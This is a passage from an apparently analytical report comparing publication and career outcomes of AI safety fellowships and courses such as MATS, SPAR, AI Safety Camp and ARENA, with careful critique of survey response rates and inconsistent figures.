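| AI Safety Camp, editions 4–6 | Arb Research, January 2024 | 101 | 21% for the first time, not counting camp projects | 8% plausibly changed course |
| ARENA 7.0 | ARENA survey, February 2026 | All 29 | Not reported | 4 in hiring processes |

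SPAR isn't in the table because it doesn't seem to have published any rates.

### Four sets of figures from MATS

In its 2024 survey of the first four cohorts, MATS found that 49% of respondents had a job or internship in alignment or control and another 29% did alignment research independently. Sixty-eight percent had published, though some of them had not written papers. The most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where a lot of alignment research first appears.

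More than half of the alumni didn't reply. If $r$ is the response rate and $p$ is the share of respondents who had published, the share of all alumni who had published must lie between

$$rp \quad\text{and}\quad rp + (1 - r),$$

which here means between 31% and 85%. The true figure is unlikely to be near either end. But people who have left a field are usually less keen to answer surveys about it, so 68% is probably too high.

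MATS reported that about 75% of fellows in the 2024 extension published their research in some form. Its figures for peer-reviewed publication seem to conflict, and the safest reading is somewhere between 43% and 57% of fellows. According to the summary, 57% of those who published got into a conference, which would be 43% of all fellows, but according to the body, 57% of the total cohort published a peer-reviewed paper. These could both be right only if about one fellow in seven published in a journal and not at a conference, which would be very unusual in machine learning. The summary fits slightly better if the figures come from the 18 people in the follow-up, because 8 out of 14 is 57% and no whole number out of 18 gives that percentage, but MATS doesn't say which group it used.

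The job figures also differ between the retrospective's summary and its body. The summary puts 6% of fellows (one of 18) at technical safety organizations, while the body puts about 17% (three) at established organizations. The body's figures add up better, since its six independent researchers, four people in PhD programs, three at established organizations, one founder and three unemployed make 17, and the one person the summary lists as learning skills in industry brings the total to 18. The definition of an organization may also differ, since one fellow took a technical job unrelated to safety at a frontier AI company.

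Most of these fellows had hoped to join a frontier AI company, but MATS found no clear case of a fellow who planned to do this and succeeded. Plans to do a PhD worked out more often. MATS regarded the three unemployed fellows as a partial failure of its own and wanted to offer more career coaching and help fellows make backup plans.

The 2025 alumni survey appears in the same unsigned and unconfirmed analysis as the figures on research plans, so it needs the same caution. According to that analysis, which is attributed to MATS, 123 people replied, 106 of whom it breaks down by cohort. The rows for those 106 add up to about 68 people (64%) who had published since the program and about 35 (33%) who had a paper at a top-tier conference. A third of the 106 were in the summer 2025 cohort and had barely had time to publish. Excluding them raises the shares to 77% and 40%.

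The analysis gives no response rate. MATS counted 446 fellows to date in its call for applicants to the summer 2026 program. If it sent the survey to about that many people, a little over a quarter answered. The employment figures are not usable. The table shows at least 83% of every cohort at AI safety organizations and at least half of every cohort at frontier companies, but the commentary below it gives the share at AI safety organizations as 50–80% or more.

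MATS also told those applicants that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security and that about 10% have co-founded startups in the field. In another announcement, MATS limited both figures to alumni who graduated before 2025. This matters to a new fellow because those alumni have had at least a year to find a job. MATS doesn't explain how it calculated the 80%, but in 2024 it was looking up where each alum worked because the survey data were incomplete. If the 80% comes from that search, missing replies affect it much less than they affect the surveys.

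### What mentors expected

Most of the fellows in the 2024 extension came from the Winter 2023-24 program. MATS had asked that program's mentors what their fellows could achieve. The mentors thought that of the 56 fellows they evaluated, 43 (77%) could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 41% could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team, and 16% could found an AI safety organization.

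The mentors' 77% forecast can't be compared directly with the 43–57% of extension fellows who got a paper through peer review. The forecast covers most of the winter cohort, including fellows who left after ten weeks, while the 43–57% covers only fellows who applied to stay longer, had their mentor's endorsement and had found funding, and possibly only those who answered a survey. These fellows should have done better than the cohort as a whole, so the forecast may have been further off than the two figures suggest.

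The achievements also differ, since a first-author paper at a top conference is much harder to get than a co-author credit on any peer-reviewed paper. But mentors were asked what fellows could do, and a fellow who could have written a first-author conference paper may have taken a job where she doesn't publish.

The publication tracker in the unsigned analysis allows a slightly better comparison, because it covers people from the winter cohort whether or not they continued. By May 2026, about two years later, 33 of the 51 people listed under that cohort and its extension (65%) had a publication of any kind. The tracker lists returning fellows under their latest cohort, so these figures exclude people who came back to MATS later and may have published more. Ten people from the cohort or its extension also answered the 2025 survey, and seven of them had a paper at a top-tier conference, but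 ten volunteers are unlikely to be representative of a cohort of 63. The mentors were probably too optimistic about the cohort as a whole.

The mentors' forecast about jobs looks even less accurate, since they predicted 41% and there were no clear successes. But mentors can judge a fellow's ability correctly and still overestimate how many companies are hiring. MATS partly blamed the shortage of safety jobs relative to the number of people who want them.

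### The other three programs

SPAR makes the strongest claim about papers, with the least evidence. It tells applicants on its website that "Most projects in SPAR result in papers" and that most lead to published papers or preprints with mentees as co-authors, but it gives no count. Preprints don't have to pass review, so a team can release one whenever it has something written up. The claim could easily be true, but it would show only that most teams finish a write-up.

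SPAR's conference acceptances are evidence of quality for the accepted projects, but SPAR doesn't say how many there were. In its announcement of a demo day on May 11, 2025, SPAR (2025) wrote that projects from that spring's round had already been accepted at conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. NeurIPS takes submissions in May and announces its decisions in the autumn, so at least some of these acceptances must have been for workshops or for work that began in an earlier round. SPAR was more careful that December, when it credited the acceptances to "previous SPAR rounds" and presented more than 90 new projects. A year later, one person could check in a few days how many of those projects had a preprint and how many had passed peer review.

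For AI Safety Camp, the best figures come from Arb Research, which surveyed participants from every edition and separately looked up the careers of 101 people from the fourth to sixth editions. Only 24 people, about 10%, answered the survey, so Arb relied more on the career search. There, Arb found 21 people who first published on AI or AI safety after the camp. Excluding those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight who plausibly changed course because of the camp.

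Arb's count excludes papers from camp projects and any work that followed directly from them, so it measures what happened to people's careers rather than whether their projects produced good papers. Arb counted this way because it thought the camp's main contribution was bringing new researchers into the field.

Eight out of 101 is 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 15%. Four of the 24 survey respondents (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, but the rate is only 1.6% if nobody who ignored the survey would have said so. Arb settled on 5–10% and used it to estimate how much the camp spends for each new researcher. Its two middle estimates are $12,000 and $30,000. Combining the best cases for cost and conversion gives $6,000, and combining the worst cases gives $60,000.

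Arb Research was not entirely independent of the camp, whose organizers had commissioned the report. It disclosed that its directors had been camp participants and that both the directors and the organizers were invited to comment before publication. Sam Holton, who did the investigation, worked independently and said he had expected nearly everyone to be heading for AI safety anyway.

Arb released its report in January 2024, and AI Safety Camp doesn't appear to have commissioned a second one. For its tenth edition, in early 2025, the camp listed results by project, including papers, follow-up grants and moves into full-time AI safety work. It didn't count how many projects achieved each, though a reader could do so from the list.

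ARENA asks participants about their careers on the last day of the course, which is too early to learn much. When it surveyed all 29 participants in its seventh course, four were in a hiring process for a technical safety job, 14 were applying for jobs and 11 planned to. These counts add up to 29, but ARENA also reported that one participant already worked on alignment part time and didn't want to go full time, so one of the counts must be too high by one. In its call for the next course, ARENA named MATS, Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute among the places where alumni had gone, but it didn't say how many had gone to each.

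ARENA doesn't seem to have followed up any cohort's capstones since 2023. It asked participants in the seventh course for the most valuable thing they had got from the program and sorted the answers into themes. Of the 46 mentions, 14 were for skills, 12 each for personal connections and confidence, and two for an impressive capstone.

### Some projects and what came of them

People wrote about the following projects because they led to publications or careers, so they show what is possible in these programs but not what is typical.

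"Near Zero-knowledge Detection of Undesired Behavior" was a SPAR project. Under SPAR's rules, a mentor would have proposed it and scoped it to fit three months of part-time work. Greta, one of the mentees, was offered an AI safety job at Google during the program and started it just as the program ended. She thought the experience had helped her get the job. The offer came before any paper was finished, so a finished paper can't have been the reason for it.

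One AI Safety Camp project turned into an organization, the AI Standards Lab. Arb's respondents mentioned several ventures they had started with people from the camp, including Apollo Research, but Arb describes only the AI Standards Lab as a direct result of work done there. A project that becomes an organization might never appear in a count of papers.

Participants in ARENA's 2023 course proposed the project that produced an automated attack on chatbots. It started from a single technique, so the group could demonstrate it on one model in a few days and add models and categories of misuse later. A group can stop a project like this at almost any point and still have a result.

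One early MATS fellow developed an idea during what was, by MATS's numbering, an extension phase. When he answered the 2024 survey, he was back at Imperial College and trying to turn the idea into a PhD project. The question was too big for a fellowship, but unlike most fellows, he had somewhere to continue working on it. Another alumnus reported that the skills and workshop paper from MATS "led directly to me getting a job in AI alignment." The publication that helped was a modest one, since workshop papers are usually shorter than main conference papers and easier to get accepted.

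Jay Bailey spent a two-week sprint on an interpretability project that his partner had proposed. It didn't lead to a paper for him, but he thinks it helped his career by keeping him out of a program that didn't suit him.

The steering-vector research that one mentor credited to an earlier MATS cohort may well have had more influence than all of these. But the mentor didn't identify the fellows or say who came up with the idea for the research, so this example doesn't help in deciding who should propose projects.

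Neither kind of proposer has a clear advantage in these cases. Several projects produced a usable result or a useful lesson well before the end. That fits the advice to start with small experiments, but the sample may be skewed because people with an unfinished project and no job offer are less likely to supply a testimonial.

### Proposer, topic and length

No program appears to have broken down its outcomes by who proposed the project. Three of them would learn little from doing so because every SPAR project comes from a mentor, every camp project from its lead and nearly every ARENA capstone from the participants. MATS has both mentor-proposed and fellow-proposed projects, and it already surveys fellows about how much control they had. It could match those answers to its publication tracker, but mentors may give stronger fellows more freedom, which would bias the comparison.

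There is also little data on which research topics lead to publications or careers. MATS reported that a third of its summer 2023 final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations and a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability, but not which of them led to papers. A breakdown by topic would be easy to misread, because an interpretability experiment on a small model can yield a paper in months, while a governance project may aim for a private memo for a few officials.

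The publication tracker in the analysis attributed to MATS comes closest to a breakdown by project length. It separates people who left after the main phase from those who continued into the extension.

| Cohort | Left after the main phase | Continued into the extension |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023-24 | 14 of 26 published (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
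| Winter 2024-25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |
| Total | 69 of 116 (59%) | 134 of 179 (75%) |

In all four cohorts, fellows who continued were more likely to publish, probably because they had more time and money. Some fellows in the 2024 extension thought the extension period was often the only time fellows produced work that outsiders could assess.

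Selection could also explain the whole difference. Mentors endorse the fellows whose projects are going well, and since MATS accepts most fellows who apply, most of the selection probably happens when fellows decide whether to apply. If publishing had nothing to do with who continued, the extension group would have contained about 123 of the 203 fellows who published. It actually contained 134. Even if the extension helped no one, mentors and fellows could have produced this gap by spotting 11 more future authors than expected by chance over four cohorts, which they could probably do by looking at who already had a draft.

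Leaving after the ten-week main phase is not a sign of failure. A participant who goes straight to a job at an AI company may publish nothing for years and still be one of the program's successes.

The same difficulty affects the programs' overall figures, because the programs admit people who were already likely to do well. In the two latest cohorts with publication data, the strongest predictor of publishing after MATS was the applicant's publication record before it. Given one fellow who published and one who didn't, a model built on application data could identify the one who published 72–78% of the time. This range overstates the model's accuracy, because the analysis tested it on the same people it was built from.

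Many fellows would have done research anyway. When MATS asked its Winter 2023-24 fellows what they would have done without the program, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% said alignment research with one. In the survey of the first four cohorts, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS. This figure is hard to use because it combines the two answers, and respondents could easily say "possibly" about a program that had paid for their housing.

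In its call for applicants for summer 2026, LASR Labs said that NeurIPS had accepted half of the papers from its spring 2025 cohort and that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security. LASR's teams choose from prepared projects, so the acceptance rate shows that 13 weeks can be enough for a good paper if the question is ready at the start. LASR has no comparison group of participants who propose their own questions, so we can't conclude from this rate that prepared questions work better.

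### Are papers the right thing to count?

Grades for MATS research plans were almost unrelated to whether fellows published. This may be partly because a paper can pass peer review without making AI any safer. Reviewers at machine learning conferences judge whether the work is new and sound, and the exclamation-mark study could meet that standard.

Citations have the same weakness. MATS advertises more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations, which is good evidence that other researchers use its fellows' work, but some of them may be using it to build more capable systems. Arb refused to rate the quality of camp research partly because it is often unclear whether a piece of work contributes more to safety or to capabilities.

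Sometimes not publishing is the safer choice. Bailey's mentor asked him not to publish his GPT-3 result, and a program that counted papers would have recorded the result as a failure whether or not the mentor was right. It would also have counted camp projects like Growing PauseAI as failures, though that project aimed to expand a campaign and had no particular reason to produce a paper.

The programs mostly accept this objection. Linsefors argued that the camp's value lies mainly in what people learn, and ARENA judges itself by skills, connections and careers. The unsigned MATS analysis calls publication "a narrow outcome." MATS still encourages extension fellows to aim for publications, and has a practical reason to, since many fellows see their publication record as an obstacle to a career. Even if a paper is a poor measure of a fellow's contribution to safety, it may help her get a job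 where she can contribute.

Alumni describe broader career benefits. In the 2025 survey, 32 people credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumés, 24 with useful professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. (The survey's commentary says skills came up less often than connections, but its own table shows the reverse.) At AI Safety Camp, 14 of 20 respondents had listed their camp work on later applications, and two thought it had been crucial to getting a grant or a job. A project can provide most of these benefits without becoming a paper, as long as the participant did real work and someone saw it.

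Average outcomes may also miss most of a program's value. When a commenter questioned whether MATS was producing people who mattered, MATS replied that the top one to five fellows in a cohort might plausibly account for most of its impact, and that it couldn't judge a fellow's career until 3 to 12 months after the program. If a few fellows do account for most of the impact, raising the publication rate from 60% to 75% could matter less than whether one of them found the right question. A program that tried to raise the rate would push everyone toward safe, quick projects, which might be wrong for that fellow.

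Checking whether anyone used the results would be more informative. For the French lie-detector test, that would mean asking a year later whether the detector's builders had read the results and changed anything. One MATS alumnus was already choosing projects this way. Of his roughly ten ideas, he planned to start with quick ones that connected with other people's work, because he didn't want to "get some LW upvotes, and then have that result slipped into oblivion."
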